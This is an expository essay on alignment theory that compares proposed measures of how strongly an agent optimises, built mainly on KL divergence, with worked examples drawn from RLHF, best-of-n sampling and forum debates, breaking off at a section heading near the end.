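# Measuring how strongly an agent optimises, and when that harms human utility

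## Outcomes, utility and KL divergence

In AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to pursue what people want, an optimiser is anything that makes some outcomes more likely than they would otherwise be. A thermostat does this for a narrow range of room temperatures, and a chess program does it for winning positions. Alignment theorists want to measure how strongly a system optimises because one that pursues a slightly wrong goal weakly may do little damage, but may do a lot if it pursues the same goal strongly. They usually measure this in bits, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which the statisticians Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951 to compare two probability distributions.

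### The setting

In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, an essay from the alignment community, an agent chooses an action, and each action gives every outcome some probability. Outcomes can be end states of the world, whole histories or, for a language model, pieces of text. The default distribution p holds the probabilities of outcomes if the agent does not act, or before it acts. The achieved distribution q holds them once the agent has acted. People disagree about how to pick the default, and the choice affects what any measure built on p means.

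They can also disagree about what the probabilities represent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out, the formalism of expected utility works equally well with someone's degrees of belief, objective chances, or the beliefs that the evidence warrants. The arithmetic below is the same for all three.

Two functions score the outcomes. Human utility u ranks and weights them by what humans want. The proxy g is the objective the agent pursues, and it resembles u imperfectly. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots in which these objects are fairly concrete. Developers fit a scoring model to the judgements of human annotators, then train a pre-trained language model to score well on it. The language model's distribution over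 texts is p before this training and q afterwards. The scoring model is g, and u is what people really want from the text. Kwa and colleagues assume some error in g, since annotators have biases and there is never enough data.

A toy example with four outcomes illustrates most of the arithmetic. Each outcome has a default probability of 1/4. Human utility u is 1 for outcomes 1 and 2, and 0 for outcomes 3 and 4. Expected human utility, the probability-weighted average of u, is therefore 1/2 by default. An agent then acts and changes the probabilities of outcomes 1 to 4 to 3/4, 0, 1/8 and 1/8 respectively.

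### Utility has no natural unit

The 1s and 0s give less information than amounts would, because the zero point and unit of a utility function are arbitrary. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. But those choices fit more than one function. Replacing u with a·u + b, where a is positive, changes the expected utility of every gamble to a times its old value plus b. This keeps the gambles in the same order, so no choice could reveal which of the two functions a person "really" has.

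*Towards Measures of Optimisation* states that "only ratios of differences in utility are real". The same is true of temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If the afternoon warmed up twice as much as the morning in Celsius, it also did in Fahrenheit, but 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because the zero point is a convention.

In the toy case, the agent raises expected human utility from 1/2 to 3/4, a gain of 1/4. Rewriting u as 5u + 20 changes the gain to 1.25, although nothing in the world has changed. The ratio of the gain to the largest possible gain (1/4 out of 1/2) is one half on either scale. A sound measure of optimisation must likewise have the same value for u and a·u + b. Otherwise, it depends partly on how the utilities are written down. The measure must also stay the same when the proxy g is rewritten in this way.

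### KL divergence

The KL divergence of q from p is

D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) · log( q(x) / p(x) ),

where the sum runs over outcomes x, and an outcome with q(x) = 0 contributes nothing. Base-2 logarithms give bits. Natural logarithms give nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. In the toy case outcome 1 has become three times as likely as before, outcomes 3 and 4 half as likely, and so

D(q‖p) = 3/4 · log₂ 3 + 0 + 1/8 · log₂ 1/2 + 1/8 · log₂ 1/2 ≈ 1.19 − 0.25 ≈ 0.94 bits.

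We can check this using an identity given in *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (Chodrow, 2017). When the default is uniform over m outcomes, the divergence equals log m minus the entropy of q, where entropy is the standard measure of uncertainty. Here that is 2 − 1.06 = 0.94, so the agent has removed 0.94 of the original 2 bits of uncertainty. An agent could remove all 2 bits only by making a single outcome certain.

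Chodrow illustrates the size of a bit with a very large deck of cards. You believe the four suits are equally common, but someone has removed all the black cards. The divergence of the real deck from your belief is 0.69 nats, or exactly 1 bit. If your belief were right, the chance of drawing 100 red cards in a row would be around 10⁻³⁰. In general, the chance of draws that match the real deck shrinks roughly as exp(−n·D) over n draws, with D in nats. For an agent, D(q‖p) is the rate at which an observer who expected the default would discover, over repeated trials, that something was interfering.

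*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) derives a logarithmic penalty for decisions from a model of search. An agent draws candidates at random until one lands in a target set that has probability P, which takes 1/P draws on average. The penalty is proportional to the logarithm of that number. If the agent always ends up in the target set and the relative probabilities within it stay the same, the KL divergence D(q‖p) is exactly log(1/P), so each extra bit doubles the expected number of draws.

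The KL divergence is usable partly because it is never negative and is zero only when q = p. This is Gibbs' inequality. Chodrow proves it with Lagrange multipliers, but a shorter proof uses the fact that ln t is at most t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. The negative of the divergence, Σ q·ln(p/q), is therefore at most Σ q·(p/q − 1), which cannot exceed zero. Equality requires p/q = 1 wherever q is positive, and then the two distributions coincide. The divergence is therefore positive whenever an agent changes the probability of any outcome.

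The order of the arguments matters. In the toy case D(p‖q) is infinite, because outcome 2 was possible by default and the agent has made it impossible. D(q‖p) is infinite only when the agent brings about something to which the default gave no probability. The two directions can differ even when no probabilities are zero. If the agent moves a fair coin to 90 per cent heads, D(q‖p) is 0.53 bits and D(p‖q) is 0.74 bits. KL divergence also violates the triangle inequality, so it is not strictly a distance. RLHF penalises D(q‖p), which averages over what happens after the agent has acted.

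Over a sequence of steps the divergences add up, in a particular way. Leinster (2017), in *A short characterization of relative entropy* ("relative entropy" is another name for KL divergence), writes the chain rule for this. In the present notation,

D(both steps) = D(first step) + Σ q(i) · D(second step, given result i),

where i runs over the results of the first step. The weights are the achieved probabilities, so changes to a branch that the agent hardly ever enters cost next to nothing. An agent that faces the four-outcome situation twice, independently, and achieves the same q both times has spent about 1.88 bits.

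The chain rule also shows how the divergence changes when outcomes are described more finely. Suppose outcome 1 is split into "1 with rain" and "1 without rain", equally likely by default. If the agent has no influence on the weather, the divergence stays at 0.94 bits. If outcome 1 now always comes with rain, the chain rule adds 3/4 × 1 bit, for a total of 1.69 bits. A finer description can never lower the divergence, because each term it adds is itself a divergence and so is at least zero. It follows that merging outcomes can never increase the divergence. This is the data processing inequality, which *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics* (2025) derives in the same way. For example, someone who cannot tell outcome 1 from outcome 3, or 2 from 4, would measure 0.46 bits.

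The number of bits we credit to an agent depends on how finely we describe outcomes. Anyone who walks through a room rearranges the air in it, so if our description included the air molecules, we would credit that person with an enormous number of bits. We can compare two agents' bits only after fixing the list of outcomes, and a sensible list leaves out differences that nobody means to count.

Leinster proves that, up to a constant factor, KL divergence is the only way of comparing two distributions that meets four conditions: it obeys the chain rule, it does not depend on the order in which the outcomes are listed, it is zero when the two distributions are equal, and it is measurable (a mild technical condition). The constant factor is just the choice of unit. The chain rule does the most to single out KL divergence. Leinster also treats a family of related quantities that obey a modified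 chain rule, so the argument for KL divergence depends on wanting optimisation to simply add up over steps. That seems reasonable for an agent that acts many times.

### Exponential tilting

So far q could be anything. An agent that pursues g as effectively as possible produces a q of a definite shape, the exponential tilt of p:

q_k(x) = p(x) · exp(k·g(x)) / Z,

where Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add to 1. At k = 0 nothing happens and q_k is the default. As k grows, outcomes that score higher on g gain at the expense of the rest, and in the limit only the top scorers remain. Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, reach this formula from a model of decision-makers with limited capacity: the agent wants the highest expected utility it can get, but a cap on KL divergence limits how far it can move from its prior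 habits. Their "inverse temperature" is k, the strength of optimisation.

The claim is that for a given D(q‖p), no distribution has a higher expected g than the tilt. The proof takes two steps. Write E_q[g] for the average of g under q, and measure D in nats. Taking logarithms in the definition of q_k and averaging under an arbitrary q gives

E_q[g] − D(q‖p)/k = (ln Z)/k − D(q‖q_k)/k.

The first term on the right does not depend on q. The second is a divergence with a minus sign, so the right-hand side is largest only when q = q_k. The tilt therefore maximises expected g minus a penalty of 1/k times the divergence from p in nats. If another q has a divergence from p no greater than the tilt's, its penalty is no larger and its total is no higher, so its expected g cannot be higher. Mathematicians usually credit the identity to Monroe Donsker and S. R. S. Varadhan, though *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan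 Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (2025) traces the finite case to an exercise in a 1959 book by Kullback.

A second way to read the identity is that maximising its left-hand side is the same task as bringing q close to q_k, which *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the distribution-matching view. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020) builds a general account of agents on that idea, with a target distribution representing the agent's preferences. Its divergence measures how far the actual distribution is from the target and shrinks as the agent succeeds, whereas D(q‖p) measures how far q is from a default and grows as the agent makes more difference. The two are easy to confuse because the literature calls both "the KL".

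Suppose, to put numbers on it, that the agent's proxy gives outcome 1 a score of 1 and everything else 0. Tilting with k = ln 9 yields the probabilities 3/4, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/12, at a cost of 0.79 bits. The q of the toy case also gives outcome 1 a probability of 3/4, but it costs 0.94, and the surplus went on pushing outcome 2 down to zero, for which this proxy offers no reward. With the full 0.94 bits a tilt would have brought outcome 1 to about 79 per cent. (No finite tilt takes a probability all the way to zero. The toy q is the limit for an agent whose proxy puts outcome 2 far below everything else.)

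*The geometry of moral decision making* (2025) proves that expected g rises strictly with k unless g is constant, so k can be used to control how strongly an agent optimises g. But the value of k depends on the scale of g, since doubling every value of g and halving k leaves the distribution q_k unchanged. If one agent has k = 3 and another has k = 5, those values can't be compared until the agents' proxies are put on a common scale, whereas the agents' divergences from a shared default can be compared directly.

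RLHF uses a KL penalty to control optimisation strength in practice. Its objective, as Kwa and colleagues write it, is expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the pre-trained model, where β equals 1/k. Developers often adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a chosen value, so they are again setting the amount of divergence rather than the penalty per nat. Real training may not reach the tilted distribution, which gives the highest expected utility, by the agent's own measure, that is possible at a given divergence.

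### What 0.94 bits leaves open

D(q‖p) trivially passes the invariance test of utility, because u does not appear in the formula, and neither does g. With a uniform default, shuffling the achieved probabilities among the four outcomes in any order does not change the divergence.

| Probabilities of outcomes 1, 2, 3, 4 | D(q‖p) | Expected human utility (default 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 3/4, 1/8, 0, 1/8 | 0.94 bits | 7/8 |
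| 3/4, 0, 1/8, 1/8 | 0.94 bits | 3/4 |
| 1/8, 1/8, 3/4, 0 | 0.94 bits | 1/4 |
| 1/8, 0, 3/4, 1/8 | 0.94 bits | 1/8 |

The agent in the first row has given humans most of what they could hope for, and the agent in the last row has taken most of it away. Both optimised by 0.94 bits, so we can't tell from that figure alone whether an agent helped or harmed humans.

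## Measures of how strongly an agent optimises

Since 2008, several alignment theorists have tried to build preferences into measures of optimisation, mostly in posts on the forum LessWrong. In their formulas, u can stand for human utility or the agent's proxy, depending on which goal we want to measure progress towards.

A small example shows how the proposed measures differ. Three outcomes, with utilities 0, 3 and 4, are equally likely by default, so doing nothing has an expected utility of 7/3, or about 2.33. A safe action guarantees the middle outcome, for an expected utility of 3. A gamble gives the worst and best outcomes a probability of 1/2 each, for an expected utility of 2. The safe action is therefore better than doing nothing, and the gamble is worse.

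### Yudkowsky's bits

The oldest proposal needs only a ranking of outcomes. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, suggested counting the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved and dividing by the number of all possible outcomes. If we weight outcomes by their default probability and take a logarithm, the optimisation power of reaching outcome x is

OP(x) = −log₂ (default probability of doing at least as well as x).

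The second-best of eight equally likely outcomes scores 2 bits, since the default does at least that well a quarter of the time. An outcome that the default matches or beats one time in a million scores 19.9 bits. If an agent's results are uncertain, we average OP(x) over q, the distribution of outcomes it achieves.

Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) works through a case with ties, in which someone flips three coins and wants as many heads as possible. Three heads score 3 bits, but two heads score only 1 bit, because half of the eight possible sequences contain at least two. One head scores 0.19 bits and no heads scores 0. Altair also defines the optimisation between two states as the difference between their scores, so going from one head to three is 2.81 bits and going back is −2.81 bits.

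In *Measuring Optimization Power*, published six weeks after the first statement, Yudkowsky interprets the score as a measure of how surprised an observer would be by a result this good if they believed no optimiser was at work.

In the three-outcome example, the gamble scores more bits than the safe action despite having lower expected utility. The default has a 2/3 chance of doing at least as well as the middle outcome, so the safe action scores log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits. The gamble has a 50% chance of scoring 0 bits and a 50% chance of scoring log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, so it averages 0.79 bits. Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel give this counterexample in *Optimisation Measures* (2023), their sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*.

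Subtracting the score of doing nothing doesn't help. Doing nothing averages 0.72 bits here, so the gamble scores 0.07 bits above it and the safe action 0.14 bits below, the reverse of their effects on expected utility. Yudkowsky's score depends only on how rare it is to do at least this well, so the middle outcome scores low even though it is nearly as good as the best one.

Altair argues that a measure of optimisation doesn't need the sizes of utilities. In a comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he distinguishes optimisers from agents. An optimiser moves the state of the world up an ordering, and a ball rolling into a crater does that without comparing options. An agent has to choose between risky options, such as a 70 per cent chance of a small gain and a 60 per cent chance of a large one, and needs numerical utilities to do so. But whether optimisation harms people depends on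 the sizes of utilities, so ignoring them is still a defect in a measure used for that purpose.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried to repair the score by weighting each outcome's default probability by how far its utility lies above that of the worst outcome. Their version asks what share of the default's expected utility, counted from the worst outcome up, comes from outcomes at least as good as x. The middle outcome then scores 0 and the best scores log₂(7/4) = 0.81 bits, so the gamble still wins, by 0.40 to 0. The repaired score also depends on the worst outcome even if it never happens. Suppose we add a fourth outcome with a utility of −1000 and a probability of zero. The best outcome's score jumps from 0.81 to 1.58 bits. (The essay claims that such an addition can push scores arbitrarily low. In fact the formula tends to Yudkowsky's original bits, since every real outcome ends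 up with nearly the same weight.)

### Wentworth's description lengths

Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, takes a different route, through data compression. An efficient code gives short strings to whatever a model considers likely: an outcome with probability m(x) takes −log₂ m(x) bits to write down. Wentworth picks a model that makes good outcomes likely,

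m(x) = 2^u(x) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add to 1. The average description length under q is then log₂ Z − E_q[u], so an agent that raises expected utility makes the world shorter to describe in this particular code. Someone who wants a house, for example, uses a code with short strings for worlds that contain the house and long strings for worlds that contain a pile of lumber. Building the house shortens the description.

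In our example Z is 1 + 8 + 16 = 25, and the three outcomes take 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits. The default needs 2.31 bits on average. The safe action lowers this to 1.64 and the gamble raises it to 2.64, which puts them in the right order. But the savings, 0.67 and −0.33 bits, are just the changes in expected utility. Doubling the utilities to 0, 6 and 8 doubles both savings, even though the preferences are the same. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes that the translation is correct but useless as a measure of optimisation power. Wentworth himself notes that each utility function has a family of codes, one for every positive multiple of u, and that nothing in the mathematics selects one of them.

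The translation explains something about goals, though it doesn't give us a unit. The average description length equals the entropy of q plus D(q‖m). If an agent can't change the total entropy, maximising expected utility amounts to making the world resemble m as closely as possible. This is the distribution-matching view again, with m representing what the agent wants.

### Altair's rate of change

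Altair (2012), in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, wanted a measure for a process that runs over time. He set two conditions. The sign of the measure should match the direction in which expected utility is moving, and constant positive optimisation should make expected utility grow exponentially, since optimisers tend to improve their own means of optimising. The plain rate of change of expected utility meets the first condition but not the second. Dividing the rate by expected utility gives exponential growth, but has the wrong sign when expected utility is negative. That left Altair with the rate divided by the absolute value of expected utility. For a single step from p to q it becomes

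(E_q[u] − E_p[u]) / |E_p[u]|.

The safe action scores 0.67/2.33 = 0.29 and the gamble scores −0.14. Doubling every utility leaves these scores the same, but adding a constant changes them. Subtracting 3 from each utility raises the safe action's score to 1, and subtracting 7/3 makes the denominator zero, which leaves the score undefined.

Altair called the absolute value ad hoc, but gave an argument for having a fixed zero. An optimiser with no resources can do nothing, so having none might be a natural zero for utility. This is plausible for an agent that mainly wants resources. For human utility, it would mean that the state in which people have no means of pursuing their goals is worth exactly zero, and no choice between gambles could confirm that. One commenter preferred to keep the plain rate of change and drop the second condition, arguing that exponential growth in utility should require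 growing power.

### The impossibility result

After these attempts MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wrote down what they wanted from a measure, in *Optimisation Measures*. Six of their desiderata are formal:

1. Small changes in p, q or u change the measure only slightly (continuity).
2. Multiplying u by a positive number changes nothing.
3. Adding a constant to u changes nothing.
4. The measure is zero whenever q has the same expected utility as p.
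5. Of two achieved distributions, the one with higher expected utility has the higher measure (strict monotonicity).
6. If an agent picks between two actions at random, its measure is the matching weighted average of the measures for the two actions (convex-linearity).

The seventh, which is informal, is that the measure should be "interesting and not weird". Above all, it shouldn't just be expected utility under another name.

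Convex-linearity, the least obvious of the six properties, holds exactly when each outcome has its own score and an agent's measure is the average of those scores. In Shannon's information theory, each message has an information content, and entropy is the average of these. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel hoped to copy this structure. Yudkowsky's bits are convex-linear by construction.

The proof that the first six leave no room for the seventh is short. By convex-linearity the measure is an average under q of some score f(x), where f may depend on p and u. An average of scores is what expected utility is, so f behaves like a utility function. By strict monotonicity f ranks all gambles in the same order as u does. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's uniqueness theorem then says that f must be a·u + b for some positive a. Finally, the default has to score zero, which fixes b. What remains is

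OP = a · (E_q[u] − E_p[u]).

The factor a can depend on the default and the utility function, but not on what the agent achieved. So for a fixed default and utility function, the measure is the gain in expected utility, in some choice of unit.

Taken literally, the desiderata conflict even without convex-linearity. By the second condition, shrinking u towards a constant leaves the measure unchanged, whether u favours q or opposes it. No value for a constant utility function could therefore be continuous with both cases. The conditions make sense once we exclude constant functions. The result was published informally. After the authors reworded the proposition, a reader found a slip in the proof, and the authors went back to the earlier wording.

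How much the theorem rules out depends on what counts as interesting. A commenter on Altair's post suggested dividing gains by the standard deviation of expected utility across the agent's options. A similar measure divides the gain by the standard deviation of u under the default. In the example that standard deviation is 1.70, so the safe action gains 0.39 standard deviations and the gamble loses 0.20. This second measure satisfies all six conditions wherever utility varies under the default, and it ignores outcomes that never happen. It compares the agent's effect with the ordinary variation in outcomes, which is often useful to know. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel allow for a cleverly chosen factor of this kind, but call their proposition "moderately strong evidence" against one. No choice of factor can make the measure count effort, probability or bits for a fixed p and u.

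### Garrabrant's least disturbance

The way out that they present, from the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, gives up convex-linearity. It starts from a measure of disturbance that has nothing to do with goals, namely KL divergence, and credits an agent only with the disturbance that its result required:

OP(q) = the minimum of D(p‖p′) over all p′ with E_p′[u] ≥ E_q[u].

An agent that changes a lot for a small gain gets a small score, because some p′ much closer to the default would have been just as good.

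For the safe action we need the cheapest p′ with an expected utility of 3. A short calculation with a Lagrange multiplier gives the probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The cost is

1/3 · log₂ 2 + 1/3 · log₂ 1 + 1/3 · log₂ 2/3 ≈ 0.14 bits.

The safe action is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits from the default, measured by D(q‖p). Most of that distance comes from making the middle outcome certain, which isn't necessary to achieve the action's expected utility.

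This formula is zero for any agent that lowers expected utility. To measure losses too, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel subtract the minimum of D(q‖p′) over all p′ at least as good as the default. This is the smallest disturbance that would undo the loss, which they treat as accidental rather than deliberate. For the gamble, that disturbance changes the probabilities of the worst and best outcomes from 1/2 each to 5/12 and 7/12. The divergence is 0.02 bits, so the gamble scores −0.02.

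| Measure | Safe action | Gamble | Doing nothing | Depends on how we write u? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in expected utility | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | Yes |
| Yudkowsky's bits | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.72 | No |
| Utility-weighted bits | 0 | 0.40 | 0.27 | No |
| Wentworth's bits saved | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | Yes |
| Altair's relative change | 0.29 | −0.14 | 0 | Yes |
| Gain in default standard deviations | 0.39 | −0.20 | 0 | No |
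| Garrabrant's bits | 0.14 | −0.02 | 0 | No |

Garrabrant's measure gets the signs right, doesn't depend on the scale or zero point of u, and is more than a rescaling of expected utility. The trade-off is that single outcomes no longer have scores. If a good and a bad outcome are equally likely by default, an agent that makes the good outcome 75 per cent likely scores 0.21 bits. An agent that makes the good outcome certain scores infinity, because it rules out the bad one. Yet tossing a fair coin to choose between the second agent and doing nothing would produce the same probabilities as the first agent.

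The score is infinite because of the order of the arguments. With D(p′‖p) in place of D(p‖p′), certainty of the good outcome would score 1 bit, and the 75 per cent agent would score 0.19. The two versions give similar scores unless the agent optimises strongly, when they can differ greatly. The reversed version is better for comparison with the KL penalty in RLHF, and it lets us split an agent's divergence by its effect on human utility.

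### What a given number of bits amounts to

Keeping only the best 1/n of the default's outcomes, with their relative probabilities unchanged, amounts to log₂ n bits of optimisation, or 9.97 bits for the top thousandth.

People who work with language models more often use best-of-n sampling. They draw n answers from the model, score each one with a reward model and keep the highest. Its cost follows from a calculation with percentiles. If we label each answer by the fraction t of default answers that it beats, the default spreads t evenly between 0 and 1, and the best of n has density n·t^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density gives

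D(q‖p) = log n − (n−1)/n nats.

For large n, the KL divergence of best-of-n from the default is nearly one nat less than log n. Best-of-n is less selective than sampling only from the top 1/n of the default, because its winner falls outside that top 1/n about 37 per cent of the time.

| n | Keep the best 1/n, D(q‖p) | Best of n, D(q‖p) | Best of n, D(p‖q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 bits | 0.28 bits | 0.44 bits |
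| 10 | 3.32 bits | 2.02 bits | 9.66 bits |
| 100 | 6.64 bits | 5.22 bits | 136 bits |
| 1000 | 9.97 bits | 8.52 bits | 1431 bits |

The last column uses the formula n − 1 − log n nats, which *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives as a bound on the divergence in the direction that Garrabrant uses. The bound grows roughly in proportion to n, rather than to log n, because best-of-n makes the worst answers extremely rare, and D(p‖q) grows large when some answers are much rarer under q than under p.

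For years papers treated log n − (n−1)/n as the exact divergence of best-of-n sampling from the default model. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. The best of n is bad only if all n draws are bad, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. The divergence never exceeds 1 bit, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. More generally, for any n, the divergence can't exceed the log of one over the default probability of the top answer.

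The formula is accurate when repeats are unlikely. If no answer has a default probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ nats, so the approximation is safe when n²δ is much less than 1. Long free-form answers usually meet this condition, but yes-or-no answers don't. Beirami and colleagues also propose an estimator that uses the default probability of the chosen answer. They conjecture that its average never falls below the true divergence. Tens of thousands of random numerical trials support the conjecture, but they have no proof. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) later adopted the correction, using the formula as a bound in its derivation.

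Yudkowsky's bits are on a slightly different scale from KL divergence. When outcomes are finely graded, an agent that does nothing scores one nat, or 1.44 bits, on average, because an ordinary draw from the default beats some of the others by luck. Restricting the default to its best 1/n of outcomes raises the average by exactly log n, which equals the KL divergence. Taking the best of 100 draws raises it by 6.04 bits, but the KL divergence is only 5.22 bits. So we can't treat a figure in Yudkowsky's bits as a KL divergence without knowing what the agent did.

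### The default and the observer

The choice of default can completely change any of these figures. *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* acknowledges that "in the absence of the optimiser" could mean that the matter making up the optimiser is gone, or that it is there but does nothing, and it isn't obvious what doing nothing involves. We can at least imagine the comparison for an AI in a box, but this is much harder for natural selection or a forest fire.

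One commenter proposed defining the default as what would happen if the optimiser's output were random noise. For an AI connected to the world by a network cable, every possible signal would be equally likely. This separates skill from physical power, because a paralysed person's default contains no arm movements, so being unable to raise an arm doesn't lower their score. Altair objected that many optimisers have no clear output channel and that random output isn't harmless. A car with random controls swerves and hits things, whereas a parked car stays still. If random signals would end well one time in a thousand, a safe result scores about 10 bits, but if the default is a parked car that would have been safe half of the time, the same result scores only one bit.

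We can compare an agent's output with noise to measure how much skill went into it, or with inaction to measure what difference deployment made. Neither default is uniquely correct, but inaction is usually the better choice if we are worried about harm. Choosing a default is easier for language models, because developers can sample from the pre-trained model.

A related complaint is that the number of bits depends on what the observer knows. Altair's draft describes space probes that land on a foggy planet and roll towards each other. This result is highly improbable to someone who expected the probes to stay where they landed, but unsurprising to someone who knows that the planet has craters. Altair accepts that the more we assume about a system, the fewer bits we will find in it.

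In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a critic argued that this makes the measure absurd, since writing an algorithm yourself would make it less of an optimiser. Altair replied that the surprise is conditional on there being no optimiser, so the result is still improbable on that hypothesis even though the programmer isn't surprised. The critic answered that with complete knowledge nothing would count as an optimiser. I think this goes too far if the default is fixed. Once we specify the physical situation we are comparing the agent with, learning how the agent works doesn't change the probabilities in that situation. The measure is still relative to our choice of which facts belong to the default and which belong to the agent. For example, if we include the crater in the default, we can't credit it with the probes' movements.

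Treating the bits as evidence for an optimiser is riskier. Yudkowsky says that highly optimised events are strong evidence of optimisation, but a commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that the score has the same weakness as a p-value. If we know that any optimiser present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimiser, even though the chance of doing so well without one is only 1 in 1024. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) adds that the definition only restates general Bayesian reasoning, so it doesn't help with tasks such as tracking the pace of AI development.

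### Bits and difficulty

Bits also don't measure how hard a result was to reach. A commenter on Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) compared two tasks. In one, the agent gets two of the numbers in a sum and has to find the third, which takes only subtraction. In the other, it has to find values that make a complicated logical formula true, a problem called SAT that no known method solves quickly in every case. If the tasks are set up so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either, a pocket calculator that does the subtraction scores as many bits as a revolutionary algorithm that solves SAT.

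Yudkowsky answers that optimisation power was never meant to measure effort. Chess is hard for a person and may be trivial for a more capable mind, so the difficulty of a problem depends on who is searching and how. Measuring how impressive a solution is requires a more complicated quantity that includes a good deal of information about the searcher. This seems right to me, but it means that a high score for optimisation power doesn't show that a system is clever.

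Another critic objected that the definition leaves out time and computing resources, so exhaustive search would score highest. The reply was that resources count indirectly. If someone will smash an AI after a year unless it produces something, an AI that spends the year on exhaustive search achieves nothing and scores nothing. The score therefore applies to a whole system, including its hardware and available time, not to an algorithm in the abstract.

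Physical effort raises the same issue. A commenter on Wentworth's post described a wall with ten rows of ten cubby-holes and ten heavy rocks. Filling the bottom row and filling the top row each pick out one arrangement from about 17 trillion, which is 44 bits, but the top row takes far more lifting. Wentworth replied that the energy used for lifting could have improved something else, so if we describe the whole world and not only the rocks, the extra energy shows up as lost optimisation elsewhere. The commenter countered that a robot might spend the same energy turning one huge die to a chosen face, which picks out one of 6 possibilities (2.6 bits), or turning a thousand small dice, which picks out one of 6¹⁰⁰⁰ (2585 bits).

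Bits do measure effort for a blind searcher, as in the model by Ortega and colleagues, where each further bit doubles the expected number of random draws. But KL divergence is only a loose guide to the number of draws needed, even among methods that only sample from the default. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses a result of Block and Polyanskiy on how many default samples it takes to imitate a target distribution within some tolerance. The number, M, depends on how much of the target's probability exceeds M times the default's. The KL divergence alone gives only an upper bound of roughly exp(D/ε), where D is the divergence in nats and ε is the tolerance. For best of ten, with D at 1.4 nats and a tolerance of 10 per cent, that bound is above a million, although ten draws are enough.

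### Many bits for a small gain

Armstrong raises the objection most relevant to danger, which is that an AI could have an enormous score without being dangerous. It might find a solution that is ten thousand bits harder to find than the best human one, yet only slightly better.

Commenters replied that this reflects the problem, not a weakness in the AI. Suppose all solutions have values between 0 and 1 and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit of optimisation is enough to reach 0.99, and a hundred more bits can add at most 0.01. This explains why the two quantities diverge, but the commenters also concede Armstrong's point.

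An agent can also do great harm with few bits of optimisation. In another example from the comments on Wentworth's post, a person likes three quarters of all possible world states and hates the rest. Getting them into a state they like takes 0.42 bits, however terrible the hated states are. Wentworth defends this result because the target is large and so easy to hit, and because satisfying this person leaves plenty of room for what others want. But an agent needs only 2 bits to push the world into the hated quarter. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* describes a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, with no way of knowing how it is set. Forcing it to either position takes one bit.

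## Splitting the divergence by its effect on human utility

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses two numbers to describe what an optimiser has done. The expected value of the true objective measures how well the optimiser did, and the KL divergence from the default, D(q‖p), measures how much it optimised. These numbers have different units, so they don't show how many bits of the divergence went into changing human utility. A standard theorem about KL divergence lets us express both in bits by splitting D(q‖p) into a part that accounts for the change in expected human utility and a part that leaves it unchanged.

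### The closest distribution with the same expected utility

In the four-outcome example, the default is uniform and humans want outcome 1 or 2. The agent that achieves the probabilities 3/4, 0, 1/8 and 1/8 raises expected human utility from 1/2 to 3/4. Many other distributions also have an expected utility of 3/4, and some are much closer to the default. Let p* be the one with the smallest divergence from p.

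This closest distribution is always the default tilted by human utility itself:

p*(x) = p(x) · exp(λ·u(x)) / Z.

λ is the strength that gives p* the same expected utility as q. Exactly one value works, because expected utility under the tilt rises steadily from its lowest possible value to its highest as λ increases. λ is positive if the agent raised expected utility, negative if the agent lowered it, and zero if expected utility stayed the same, in which case p* is p. In the example, λ is ln 3 and the probabilities under p* are 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8.

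The divergence then splits exactly:

D(q‖p) = D(p*‖p) + D(q‖p*).

To prove this, write the ratio q/p as q/p* times p*/p, take logarithms and average under q:

D(q‖p) = D(q‖p*) + E_q[ln(p*/p)].

The logarithm in the last term is λ·u(x) − ln Z, so its average under any distribution depends only on that distribution's expected utility. Since q and p* have the same expected utility, averaging under p* instead of q gives the same result, D(p*‖p), which completes the proof. The identity also shows that p* is the closest to p of all distributions with this expected utility, because it holds for every such q, and D(q‖p*) is positive unless q = p*.

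The aligned component is D(p*‖p), with a minus sign if the agent lowered expected human utility. The orthogonal component is D(q‖p*). ("Orthogonal" here means only that these bits leave expected utility unchanged. Alignment theorists also use the word for goals that have nothing to do with human preferences.)

### Where the identity comes from

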